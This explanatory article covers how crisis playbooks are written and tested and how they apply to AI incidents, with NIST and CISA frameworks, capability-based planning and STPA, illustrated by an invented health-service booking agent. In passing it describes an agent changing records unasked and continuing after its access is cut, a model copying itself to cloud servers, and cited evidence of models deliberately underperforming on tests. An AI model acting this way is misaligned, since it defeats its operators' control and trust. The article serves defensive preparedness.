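# Crisis playbooks: how prepared response plans are written and tested, and their use for AI incidents

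## What a playbook is and why it is written before the event

A crisis playbook is a document that an organisation writes before an emergency so that the people in charge can decide and act quickly when one happens. Each playbook covers one kind of crisis and sets out the observation or threshold that starts the response (the trigger), who may make decisions, what actions they can take, and how to carry them out. Computer-security teams have used playbooks for years, mostly against intruders. Companies and governments now also write them for AI incidents, which are events that cause or threaten harm because someone attacks or misuses an AI system, or because the system malfunctions or acts outside its instructions.

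The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave much of the work on AI incident response to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that publishes technical standards. The plan, as quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), directs NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards, response frameworks and response teams' portable kits take account of AI.

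Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of the word "playbook" to 1511. In American football it means the notebook of a team's plays, often with diagrams, which the players memorise before the season starts. Business and politics borrowed the word for any set of tactics. The US government formally adopted it for federal cybersecurity in May 2021, when Executive Order 14028 called for a "standard set of operational procedures (playbook)" for civilian agencies. The job went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps those agencies defend their networks. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) came out that November and contains two playbooks, one for incidents and one for software flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

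In an invented example, a national health service books appointments with an AI agent from an outside firm. An agent is an AI system that can act through software tools as well as answer questions. One morning, clerks at two hospitals notice that the agent has started changing patient records without being asked. They do not know why, or how many records it has changed. Switching the agent off would stop the changes, but also stop booking at every clinic that relies on it.

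### Playbook, plan, runbook, checklist

Four kinds of document would be in use that morning, and people often confuse them.

| Document | What it is for | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the organisation's aims, roles and resources for emergencies in general | Senior managers and heads of department, mostly in quiet times |
| Playbook | Gives the trigger, decision-makers, options and steps for one kind of crisis | The people who run the response, while they run it |
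| Runbook | Gives the detailed technical steps for one task inside a playbook | The engineer who carries out the task |
| Checklist | Shows which steps the team has finished, and when | Whoever keeps track of the response |

In the health service, the plan puts the director of operations in charge of any emergency response. The playbook covers incidents in which a supplier's AI agent alters data. One of its steps is to cut off the agent's access to patient records, and a runbook gives the engineer the commands for doing so. The checklist has a line for that step, with a space to record the time.

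In practice, people use these terms more loosely. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template with a blank for the agency's name, is a plan in the sense above because it lays out processes, responsibilities and the phases of a response. *We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World* (Trent, 2026) describes runbooks in which a person reads an alert, works out how far the damage reaches, isolates a machine, deletes the malicious software and restores from backup. CISA's playbooks include a checklist at the back, with columns for the procedure, the action taken and the date of completion.

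In NIST's main guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), an organisation sets its policy and plan first and derives its procedures from them. A playbook is one of several formats for those procedures, and presents them as "actionable steps or tasks for people to perform". According to the guide, this format can make procedures more usable. This modest claim does not cover choosing between options, which matters a great deal when each has serious drawbacks.

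### Why the work comes first

In a crisis, people are short of time, information and, less obviously, permission to act. Someone must have the authority to switch off a service that patients use, a lawyer must be satisfied that the contract allows it, and the supplier must agree that the decision is the customer's to make. These questions can take longer to settle than the technical ones, but an organisation can settle most of them before a crisis.

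The crisis playbook of the U.S. Digital Service, a team of technologists whom the White House and federal agencies called on in emergencies, shows all three shortages. Its staff usually had little warning. They learned to distrust the first data they saw until they had checked it through interviews and field visits. They also needed permission to act. The playbook's appendix describes how the team working on the 2022 infant formula shortage got approval, in about a week, for a process to download files from an outside server. The playbook gives this as an example of quick approval. It probably was quick, because the team was working on a national emergency and the data were going to be public anyway, but a health service whose agent is rewriting records cannot wait that long.

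Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organisation's policy state who has the authority to confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. Leaders may want to keep the largest decisions, such as closing a critical service, for themselves. Where an outside provider handles part of the response, Nelson and colleagues also want the contract to define what it may do without asking, such as whether it may deactivate a service at once to contain an incident. In the invented case the agent belongs to a supplier, so a missing contract clause could delay the response longer than a missing command would.

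CISA itself had to respond to an incident without a prepared playbook. In May 2026 the security firm GitGuardian asked for help alerting the agency to a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor had published dozens of CISA's internal credentials there, including keys to government cloud servers, and that they had been public for almost six months. CISA then published its lessons from the incident. HSToday's *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident* reports that the agency had never made a playbook for GitHub and cloud services, and spent time writing one in the early stages of the incident. This is one organisation's account of one incident, so it suggests that lacking a playbook takes time away from the response but doesn't establish how much.

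Permission seems to have been the problem in another case, a break-in at a federal agency through an unpatched flaw in mapping software. Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach* reports that the agency had response plans, but they were out of date and nobody had tested them. The lack of clear procedures delayed outside help and restricted access to security tools during the investigation.

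Nelson and colleagues concede that nobody can write detailed procedures for every possible situation. They suggest writing procedures for the most common kinds of incident, and for important processes that an organisation may need urgently in an emergency, such as rebuilding the system through which staff log in. The second kind is more useful when a crisis is unexpected. For example, it is worth rehearsing how to cut off an AI agent's access, because that procedure is useful whatever has gone wrong with the agent.

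### A real specimen

The U.S. Digital Service playbook is a draft that the team last revised internally in February 2023. It became public in July 2026 with light edits and redactions. 18F's *Other resources*, a page on an unofficial site of current and former federal employees, links to it.

The authors define a crisis as "an emergent call to action that warrants a quick response", and add that crises are typically high-stakes matters of national significance with a lot of visibility. Their five plays are these:

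1. Question the problem and the solution that others hand you at the start.
2. Build relationships with the people who do the detailed work as well as with their bosses.
3. Put accurate information in front of decision-makers before anything else.
4. Protect the team and yourself.
5. Take the time, quickly, to set up processes that you can repeat.

The advice under the first play is that a team building a tool should state the hypothesis behind it, so that someone can test whether the tool addresses the real problem. Under the second, staff should call rather than email, because people often stop answering email in a crisis and may be more candid when nothing is in writing. Under the fourth, more than one person should be able to do each critical task. Under the fifth, a team of more than six to eight people should name leads to deal with senior officials, so that everyone else can work.

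By the definition at the head of this section, it is hardly a playbook, because it has no trigger, no menu of actions and no condition for stopping. The team more or less explains why. Its projects arrive with no roadmap and no exit criteria, so it could prepare only a way of working. That suits a team that may face anything. The health service can be much more specific because it knows which agent it has bought and which records the agent can reach.

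### The parts of a playbook

A full playbook for a known kind of event has eight parts:

- Scope: the events that the playbook covers, and those that it leaves to other documents.
- Trigger: the observation or threshold that activates it.
- Severity level: a grade for how bad the event is, which fixes how many people to call and how senior they must be.
- Decision-maker: the person who may choose among the options, with a deputy for when that person is asleep or on a plane.
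- Options: the prepared actions, each with its costs, in the manner of the menus that military staffs and financial authorities keep.
- Steps: what people do, and in which order, once the decision-maker has chosen.
- Messages: draft wording for staff, suppliers, regulators and the public.
- Condition for ending: the state of affairs in which the team may stand down.

CISA's incident playbook has a good example of the first part, in a box headed "When to use this playbook". The box limits the playbook to confirmed malicious activity for which the agency has declared a major incident or cannot yet reasonably rule one out. This covers an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account, but not a user who clicks on a fraudulent email without further consequence, or incidents that seem to result only from unintentional behaviour. Such limits spare an agency from calling out its whole response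 team over one infected laptop. However, excluding unintentional behaviour becomes a problem when an AI agent misbehaves with no attacker behind it.

### The incident-response life cycle

Playbooks are part of a longer routine called the incident-response life cycle. In plain words, its stages are prepare, detect, respond, recover and learn. The routine goes back to the Morris worm of November 1988, which knocked out a large share of the early internet. NIST published its first guide to building a response team in 1991. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces how this early work led to Special Publication 800-61, which appeared in 2004 and reached its third revision, the guide by Nelson and colleagues, in April 2025.

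The 2012 second revision drew the life cycle as a circle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. A separate team worked through the circle once per incident. Nelson and colleagues explain that this was realistic when incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and usually ended within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

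NIST's new incident response model has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are preparation, and they continue all the time as part of running the organisation. Detect, Respond and Recover are the incident response itself. Lessons from every function feed into a category called Improvement instead of a final learning phase, and staff should often share a lesson as soon as they have it, without waiting for recovery to finish. An organisation writes its playbook during preparation, uses it from detection to recovery, and amends it whenever somebody finds a fault.

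The third revision also contains less guidance on how to carry out a response. NIST no longer thinks it feasible to keep these details in one static publication, because they change so often and differ so much between organisations. Each organisation therefore has more to write for itself.

### Four kinds of AI incident

Raunak and Cihon divide AI incidents into those where the AI system is the object of an attack and those where it is the subject, meaning that its misuse or malfunction causes harm. When writing playbooks, it helps to separate misuse from malfunction and to treat the worst case as its own category, which gives four kinds of incident.

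In an attack on an AI system, an adversary steals the model, corrupts its training data or slips it hostile instructions inside an innocent-looking message (a prompt injection). In misuse, the system does what a user wants and the user wants something harmful, such as help with a weapon or with a hacking campaign. In a malfunction, the system fails without any ill will: it invents facts, say, or meets the letter of its goal while defeating the purpose. In a loss of control, an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is hard or impossible. US agencies have a broader term, "SI control incident", which in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) takes in any significant uninstructed action that breaches an operator's limits. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal documents have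 used for AI since autumn 2026.)

Ordinary cyber procedures fit attacks best because they were written with attacks in mind. The legal definition that NIST uses describes a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system without lawful authority, or that violates law or security policy. This covers a thief breaking into an AI system just as it covers a thief breaking into any other system. In his slides, Nelson places cases where AI is the victim or target within the working definition that NIST shares with CISA. He places cases where AI is the deceiver, such as when it writes a better fraudulent email, outside that definition.

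Read generously, the legal definition also covers the health service's agent, since altered records are damage to integrity. But the standard response steps do not fit AI incidents well. They have responders find the intruder, isolate the machine, remove what the intruder left and restore a clean copy. A malfunction has no intruder, and the clean copy may have the same fault. In a case of misuse, the system may be working properly, and the useful steps are to close the user's account and warn anyone in danger. Isolating one machine may do little against an agent that holds credentials for several connected services, a difficulty that participants raised at a NIST workshop in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that even with attacks on AI, the usual monitoring may miss a prompt injection, and investigators may be unable to reproduce what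 happened because a model can give different outputs under similar conditions.

NIST's account of that workshop, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026), lists an update of SP 800-61 among the next steps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the warning behind the update, that conventional life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. The article describes a planned Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse and malfunction. Organisations will therefore have no finished federal model for some time when they write playbooks for the kinds of incident that fit conventional life cycles worst.

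The health service cannot tell on the first morning which kind of incident it has. A patient's message may have carried hidden instructions, which would make it an attack. A clerk may be using the agent to tamper with records, or the supplier may have shipped a faulty update. If the agent goes on changing records after engineers have withdrawn its access, the service has to consider the fourth kind. The evidence to tell these apart may take days to collect, and the records are already changing, so the playbook's first steps have to make sense for all four.

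## Choosing which events to prepare for

The crises planners prepare for depend on how they organise their playbooks. The health service could use event-based planning, writing a playbook for each thing that might go wrong with its booking agent, such as a faulty update from the supplier. Each playbook can be very specific, but staff have to identify the event before they know which playbook to open.

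In symptom-based planning, a playbook begins with something staff can see, such as records changing when nobody has asked for a change, and its first steps make sense whatever the cause. Capability-based planning is even less tied to a single event. Planners imagine many different events, work out what the organisation would need to do in each, and build the abilities that many of them require. For the health service, one of these would probably be restoring yesterday's records quickly.

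### Backing the likeliest event

From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic topped the UK's national risk register, which ranks threats by likelihood and impact. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses the register as its main example of planning that relies on a prediction. The virus that arrived in 2020 was a coronavirus that people without symptoms could pass on, which the influenza planners had not anticipated.

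The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", although in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad had thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt with just one type of pandemic, and the government virtually abandoned it at the first encounter with Covid-19. It also had no system it could scale up for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating them. The inquiry found that a coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable" (The National, 2024).

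It is hard to know how much of the damage came from choosing the wrong event. Hallett says only that better preparation might have avoided some of the human harm and financial cost. She also criticises overly complex institutions, groupthink among advisers and a failure to learn from earlier exercises, and she considers the UK ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. With those faults, the government might have handled influenza badly too.

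The US government's *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) cover 15 events, from a nuclear explosion to a major hurricane. A government chart, *HSPD-8* (2005), shows how officials meant to use them. The scenarios illustrate major events, a task list covers what responders might have to do in them, and a capability list sets out what federal, state, local and tribal bodies should be able to do. Any bias in the scenarios could therefore carry over into the capability list.

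The scenarios were strongly biased towards deliberate attacks. According to *Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition*, these made up 12 of the 15, and the other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake in a major city and a hurricane on the East Coast. Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016) gives a projected toll of 87,000 deaths for the influenza scenario, compared with 13,000 deaths and injuries combined for an anthrax attack. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the choice of scenarios skewed the capability list towards terrorism, and that the same mid-2000s set continued to shape the list long after the threats had changed.

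Listing an event doesn't prepare anyone for it, either. The scenarios included a hurricane, but after Hurricane Katrina a White House review still called on the federal government to prepare actively for all types of emergency, "including the most catastrophic".

### Starting from symptoms

Nuclear operators changed how they wrote emergency procedures after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The findings of the President's Commission on the accident show why.

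A relief valve opened correctly at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. The valve then failed to close, and cooling water began to escape. A control room light showed only that the valve had been signalled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones.

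Emergency pumps came on automatically and pushed in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had been trained to keep the pressuriser's water at a set level and feared that the system was filling up completely, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The leak went on for over two hours, much of the core was out of the water for long periods, and the fuel was severely damaged.

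The most useful finding for anyone writing a playbook is that full pumping would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open. The operators could have saved the core without diagnosing the valve, by recognising that the core was losing its cooling and keeping the water flowing.

Other investigators blamed operator error. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the operators could have kept the accident minor, but did not think this explained the fundamental causes. Some of the plant's procedures were inadequate, including the one for a stuck relief valve, which left out the fact that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve. The same type of valve had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977, and operators there had wrongly interfered with the pumps. Both the manufacturer and the regulator investigated,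 but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

The American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system when it licensed plants. A 1974 study commissioned by the government had shown that small breaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences, but the NRC did not use it systematically. The NRC had neglected a more likely event in favour of a more dramatic one, which complicates the lesson of the British case, where planners had put too much weight on the most likely event.

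In 1979, emergency procedures at nuclear plants were event-oriented, so an operator had to identify the accident to know which procedure applied. The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report*, published that year, called for procedures that were "unambiguous and useful in crisis control". It also noted that the standard accidents used in plant design only represented classes of events, so an operator could face an event that matched none of them.

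The replacement appears in the NRC's *Clarification of TMI Action Plan Requirements* (1983), which told plants to adopt "function oriented" procedures. A function, in this sense, is something that must go on working for the plant to be safe. The same document required a control-room display with information on five matters:

- control of the nuclear reaction;
- cooling of the core and removal of its heat;
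- integrity of the cooling system;
- control of radioactivity;
- conditions inside the containment building.

With procedures of this kind, operators check whether each function is holding and take steps to restore one that is failing, even if they don't yet know what broke. The NRC expected this to help with a wide range of faults, including several failures at once, "without the need to diagnose specific events". *Task HF4*, the NRC's programme for upgrading the procedures, had the same objective. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adds that operators then don't need to rely on remembered responses in a complicated event. They still do some diagnosis, because they follow a set logic to select a procedure, but it is generally easier to tell that the core is too hot than which valve has stuck.

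Symptoms can mislead people as well. The operators at Three Mile Island were in fact responding to one, the water level in the pressuriser, and it led them to do the wrong thing. Wood-Leaver and Associates' *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a study for the US government, raises a related worry: different accidents can produce similar symptoms, which may leave operators with an ambiguous picture and an ineffective response. The study's remedy is to trace possible accident sequences and the operator's actions in each, and to check that the guidance leads to the right response every time. Planners who write symptom-based procedures therefore still need a good set of events, to find out where the procedures break down. (Formal testing of the new procedures became a discipline of its own.)

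The health service must protect the accuracy of patient records, clinics' ability to book, and staff's ability to stop the agent. If records are becoming inaccurate, suspending the agent's write access is sensible whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a clerk or a faulty update. But clerks would see the same symptom if the supplier were correcting thousands of wrongly formatted dates and had forgotten to tell the hospitals. Stopping that job halfway might leave the records worse than before.

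### Building capabilities for many futures

Mengesha and colleagues from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce propose a method for governments that don't know which AI crisis to expect. They object to ranking AI risks by likelihood because experts' forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or expected less than once in 100,000 years, so it may exclude novel AI risks.

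They argue that it is easier to describe what a government would have to do. For example, an unreleased AI model might copy itself onto rented cloud computers. Without knowing how probable this is, officials can ask today who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult, and what legal power it would need to make the cloud company act.

The team first collects scenarios that differ as much as possible. It takes four classes of threat and splits each by three yes-or-no distinctions, which gives eight combinations per class.

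| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI capability concentrated or diffuse | Harm tangible or intangible | AI has improved itself recursively, or not |
| Power concentration | Outcome intended or unintended | Use legitimate or illegitimate | AI acts autonomously, or a human must approve |
| AI and biology | Outcome intended or unintended | Use legitimate or illegitimate | AI capability concentrated or diffuse |
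| AI and cyber attack | Outcome intended or unintended | AI capability concentrated or diffuse | AI acts autonomously, or a human must approve |

The team looks for a scenario for each combination and picks the most severe if several fit. This helps prevent one kind of event from crowding out the rest, as happened in the American list. It doesn't remove bias, as the team acknowledges, because someone still chooses the classes and axes, but it makes those choices visible. The full design would have 32 scenarios. The paper gives the library's actual total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

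The second step is to list capabilities, each of which pairs a function with a target. For example, "contain × deployment" is a government's ability to contain an AI system already in use. The team listed 65 capabilities.

In the third step, raters take one capability and one scenario at a time and answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
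- Deployable (D): could a generally competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically take its place?

They also score each action from 1 to 3 on two measures. Effectiveness (E) runs from negligible to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) are the harm the action itself does. An X score of 1 means the action takes only money and effort, and a 3 means its harm lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger from the original threat. Each scenario has a separate severity score (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

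These ratings depend heavily on timing, so raters divide a scenario into points in time and look for the earliest one when the need exists, a government acting in good faith would agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They write down their reasons before giving a score.

The last step is to choose a decision rule, which turns the ratings into priorities. The "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios and seldom backfire. For a capability c, it counts scenarios:

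No-regret(c) = the number of scenarios in which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2.

The "insurance" rule looks for capabilities that nothing can replace in a very severe crisis:

Insurance(c) = the number of scenarios in which N = 1, E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2.

Neither rule uses D. Organisations use that gate later, to decide which capabilities they must build in advance and which they can leave until the event happens.

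#### A worked example

The health service can use the same rules on a smaller scale. In this invented matrix, severity 1 means harm at one hospital, 2 means harm at many, and 3 means harm the service cannot stop by its usual means. A = 1 in every cell except the one marked "not applicable".

| Capability | Clerk tampers with records (S = 1) | Message hides an instruction (S = 2) | Supplier ships a faulty update (S = 2) | Agent goes on after losing access (S = 3) | No-regret | Insurance |
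|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene × supplier and hospitals | N=0, E=2, X=1 | N=0, E=2, X=1 | N=1, E=2, X=1 | N=0, E=2, X=1 | 4 | 1 |
| Suspend × agent's write access | N=0, E=2, X=1 | N=1, E=3, X=2 | N=1, E=3, X=2 | N=0, E=1, X=2 | 3 | 2 |
| Shut down × booking system | Not applicable | N=0, E=3, X=3 | N=0, E=3, X=3 | N=1, E=3, X=3 | 0 | 1 |

Suspending write access passes the no-regret test in the first three scenarios. It fails in the fourth because the agent has another way in, so the suspension achieves almost nothing (E = 1). For insurance, only the second and third scenarios qualify, because the first is too mild and E is too low in the fourth.

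Shutting down the whole booking system fails the no-regret test in every scenario. Patients whose records the agent never touched would miss appointments, so X is always 3. The shutdown scores 1 for insurance because it is the only response that works in the fourth scenario.

Convening the supplier and hospitals therefore comes first under the no-regret rule, while suspending access comes first under the insurance rule. The scores also depend on the severity threshold. Mengesha and colleagues describe insurance as covering only the worst case, but their formula also includes severity 2, and they report results using a stricter version (S = 3). Under that version, the shutdown scores 1 and the other two score 0.

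#### What the pilot found

The team tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. The researchers rated each of these themselves, at most twice, instead of asking a large panel of experts. They call the assessments "arguably underpowered" and treat the rankings as tentative. The pilot is better evidence that a small team can run the procedure than that governments should buy any particular capability.

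Most of the decision rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and joint action between countries near the top. If this held up with more raters, a government could start work before deciding how much risk it was willing to run. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, containing deployed AI systems ranked first, meeting the test in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions met it in 4%. The capabilities needed only in existential scenarios were all forms of containment, covering computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure.

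Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, which the team takes to mean that a single gap could make the whole response fail. The method may exaggerate this somewhat. It counts a capability as necessary if the response would fail without it or without other measures that depend on it, so every step in a long series of dependent measures can qualify. The figure of 12 also applies only to the most demanding scenarios. Still, a government that can detect a runaway system but can't stop it is plausibly not much better off than one that can't detect it.

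The team also compared the capabilities each class of crisis needed with those a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, but only 38% for biology and 36% for cyber attack, where existing institutions can do more of the work. The team suggests naming a lead institution for each class and checking contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators in advance, both of which are inexpensive.

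### Concrete steps and limited money

A label such as "contain × deployment" gives a responder little to act on, because it doesn't identify the company to call, the account to suspend or the person who can order it. Broad capabilities are useful for organizing a budget, but somebody has to turn them into steps for a particular system, and most of those steps depend on what has happened. Mengesha and colleagues accept part of this criticism, acknowledging that their method covers what a government should be able to do but leaves out triggers, and that a capability's rank doesn't settle how much to spend on it. They see more value in combining breadth with detail than in work on a single class of incident, such as RAND's outline of a plan for loss of control.

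Likelihood is harder to do without than they suggest. Hallett recognises that politicians face competing demands for public money, and that preparation means paying for something that may never happen. If a health service can afford only two of its three capabilities this year, it will want to know which incidents are most likely.

Suppose it thinks that clerks' tampering will account for 70% of incidents, hidden instructions for 15%, faulty updates for 14%, and an agent that goes on after losing access for 1%. It can score each response by adding up these percentages instead of counting scenarios. Under the no-regret rule, convening scores 100%, suspending access 99% and shutting down 0%, so the order stays the same. Under the insurance rule, convening scores 14%, suspending access 29% and shutting down 1%. Shutting down had tied with convening when scenarios were counted, but now it scores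 far lower. A manager who trusts the percentages will save money by leaving the shutdown out, but will have no shutdown plan ready if an agent goes on after losing access.

This is the team's reason for giving every scenario the same weight. But equal weights are also a judgement, as the team acknowledges, because the weight each type of event gets then depends on how many scenarios in the library cover it. If 12 of 15 scenarios were about terrorism, the effect would be much the same as explicitly deciding to care mostly about terrorism.

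A reasonable compromise is to trust likelihood estimates where experience supports them. American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years by 1979, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded from the 1974 study that an accident like this one "should have been expected" in that time. Even then, the NRC task force thought that probability estimates worked best for comparing designs, because in some areas the estimates were too uncertain to be useful. A health service can probably count clerks' errors and failed software updates, but it has hardly any basis for estimating how likely an agent is to evade its controls, so it should set aside a little money for that case without relying on an estimate.

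### Finding scenarios through hazard analysis

Binary axes help planners cover a range of scenarios, but they don't show how a particular organisation could fail. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and other dangerous industries, is better suited to finding those failures. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) recommends it to AI companies, whose published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of finding hazards.

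The analysis starts with losses, the outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. For the health service, one loss is a patient receiving the wrong treatment. Analysts then identify hazards, conditions that lead to a loss when other circumstances are at their worst, such as false entries in the records that doctors use. Next they draw the control structure, which shows who or what can give orders to whom and what information comes back. The drawing alone might show that clerks can see the agent's bookings but that nobody routinely sees its other changes.

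The third stage takes each order in the drawing and considers four ways in which it could become unsafe. For the order "withdraw the agent's access to patient records", these might be:

- Nobody gives the order, although the agent is altering records.
- An engineer gives it while the agent is halfway through merging two files, and one patient's allergies vanish.
- The order comes too late, after the nightly backup has replaced good records with altered ones.
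- The order lasts for the wrong length of time, and the agent gets its access back before the supplier has found the fault.

In the last stage, analysts write loss scenarios, which describe how each of these could happen. The order might come late because clerks reported the problem to a help desk that closes at five, or because the contract lets only the supplier withdraw access. These scenarios are especially useful for a playbook because they include failures of the response itself, which lists of threats usually omit.

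Mylius cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. According to the published account, the analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if they had done it at the start. This is encouraging given the effort, but it is a judgement in hindsight about one company's systems. The method also depends on an accurate drawing, which will be wrong if an AI agent has access that nobody has recorded. It typically yields several unsafe versions of every order, far too many to write playbooks for, so planners still have to choose, and they can start with the losses that matter most.

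### The event for the health service

The health service's most frequent problem with its booking agent will probably be an outage, but clinics can already take bookings by telephone. An agent that nobody can stop would be the most frightening case, but the first hour would look much like that of a faulty update. The service therefore writes its first playbook for an event in which the agent is changing patient records that nobody asked it to change, and the cause is unknown.

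This event is narrow enough for concrete steps because the service knows the agent, the supplier and the records. It is defined by a symptom that clerks can recognise, and it includes attacks, misuse, malfunctions and loss of control, so nobody has to establish the cause before acting. Outages, stolen records and clerks' typing mistakes belong in other documents, as do bulk corrections that the supplier has announced beforehand. This last exclusion covers the reformatted dates.

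The planners keep their four scenarios and add a fifth, in which the backup copies altered records over good ones, to check whether the steps work in each. They start with an up-to-date list of contacts at the supplier and every hospital, because it takes little effort and is useful in every scenario. They then make sure that an engineer can suspend the agent's write access. They also prepare to shut down the entire booking system. In most scenarios a shutdown would do more harm than necessary, but it would be the only way to stop the agent if it kept changing records after an engineer suspended its access.

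## What activates a playbook and who may act on it

The health service's playbook for unrequested changes to patient records now needs a trigger. A first draft might read: "Activate this playbook if the agent behaves abnormally and patients may be at risk." This would be close to useless at seven in the morning, though nobody in the planning meeting would object to it. It doesn't define "abnormally" or make anyone responsible for checking. One clerk might consider three odd changes abnormal, while another, who has seen the agent do odd things since it arrived, might not.

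SC Media, a trade publication on computer security, criticises response plans that tell staff to "escalate to leadership" or "convene the crisis team", because such phrases state an intention without giving anyone a procedure. Triggers often have the same fault. Staff can use a trigger if they can observe it, if one of them has the job of watching for it, and if any two of them would read it the same way. A better draft would be:

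> The duty officer activates this playbook when the audit log shows that the agent made ten or more changes within an hour that were outside the appointments calendar and matched no request from staff or patients. The officer also activates it when clerks at two hospitals report such changes within an hour. Bulk corrections that the supplier announced beforehand do not count.

The duty officer can count entries in a log, and anyone who checks the decision later can count them too. Someone has to be on duty at night, and the agent must not be able to edit the log. The sentence about clerks applies when the log is broken or incomplete.

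The number ten is partly arbitrary. An officer who sees nine changes, one of which deletes a penicillin allergy, shouldn't wait for a tenth. The playbook can therefore require the officer to act at ten changes and let them act on their own judgement below that.

Fixed thresholds also give people a reason to stay just under them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) addresses this problem in a proposal for AI systems that companies use internally. Measures that track a system over weeks or months would set the normal level of control, which makes the rules harder to game. A single test result could still tighten controls at once if it crossed a threshold declared beforehand. Mehta also cites evidence that some models deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, so a trigger that relies on one test may never go off.

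Some people need to hear about an event before anyone acts on it. In November 2026 CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). The health service could set a lower trigger, such as three unexplained changes in an hour, at which the duty officer informs the director of operations but takes no other action.

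### Severity levels

The US government grades cyber incidents from 0 to 5 on its Cyber Incident Severity Schema, part of CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, first published in 2016. Agencies use the schema to agree on how bad an incident is, how urgently to respond, how senior the coordinators must be and how much to invest, according to an annex to the plan. The definitions below draw on SecurityWeek's account of the presidential directive behind the schema.

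| Level | Meaning | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or inconsequential event | The affected organisation |
| 1, green | Unlikely to affect public health or national security | The affected organisation, with routine outside help if it needs any |
| 2, yellow | May affect public health or national security | The affected organisation, with some of the federal coordinating groups |
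| 3, orange | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on them | Normally all the federal coordinating groups |
| 4, red | Likely to have a significant effect on them | As at level 3 |
| 5, black | Imminent threat to essential services on a wide scale, the stability of government or American lives | As at level 3 |

CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft revision of the plan, sets out the arrangements from level 2 upwards. Incidents at level 3 or above officially count as "significant". For these incidents, the Justice Department and the FBI lead the pursuit of the attackers, CISA leads technical help to the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. A federal agency under attack runs its own recovery, as does a private company, usually without federal involvement.

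A temporary body called the Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings the lead agencies together. The National Security Council (NSC) can call for one, as can the Cyber Response Group, a standing policy group run from the White House. Any two of the Cyber Response Group's member agencies can also call for one if they agree. The Secretary of Homeland Security can require one when an attack threatens infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic. Because there are several ways to convene the group, one absent official is less likely to delay it.

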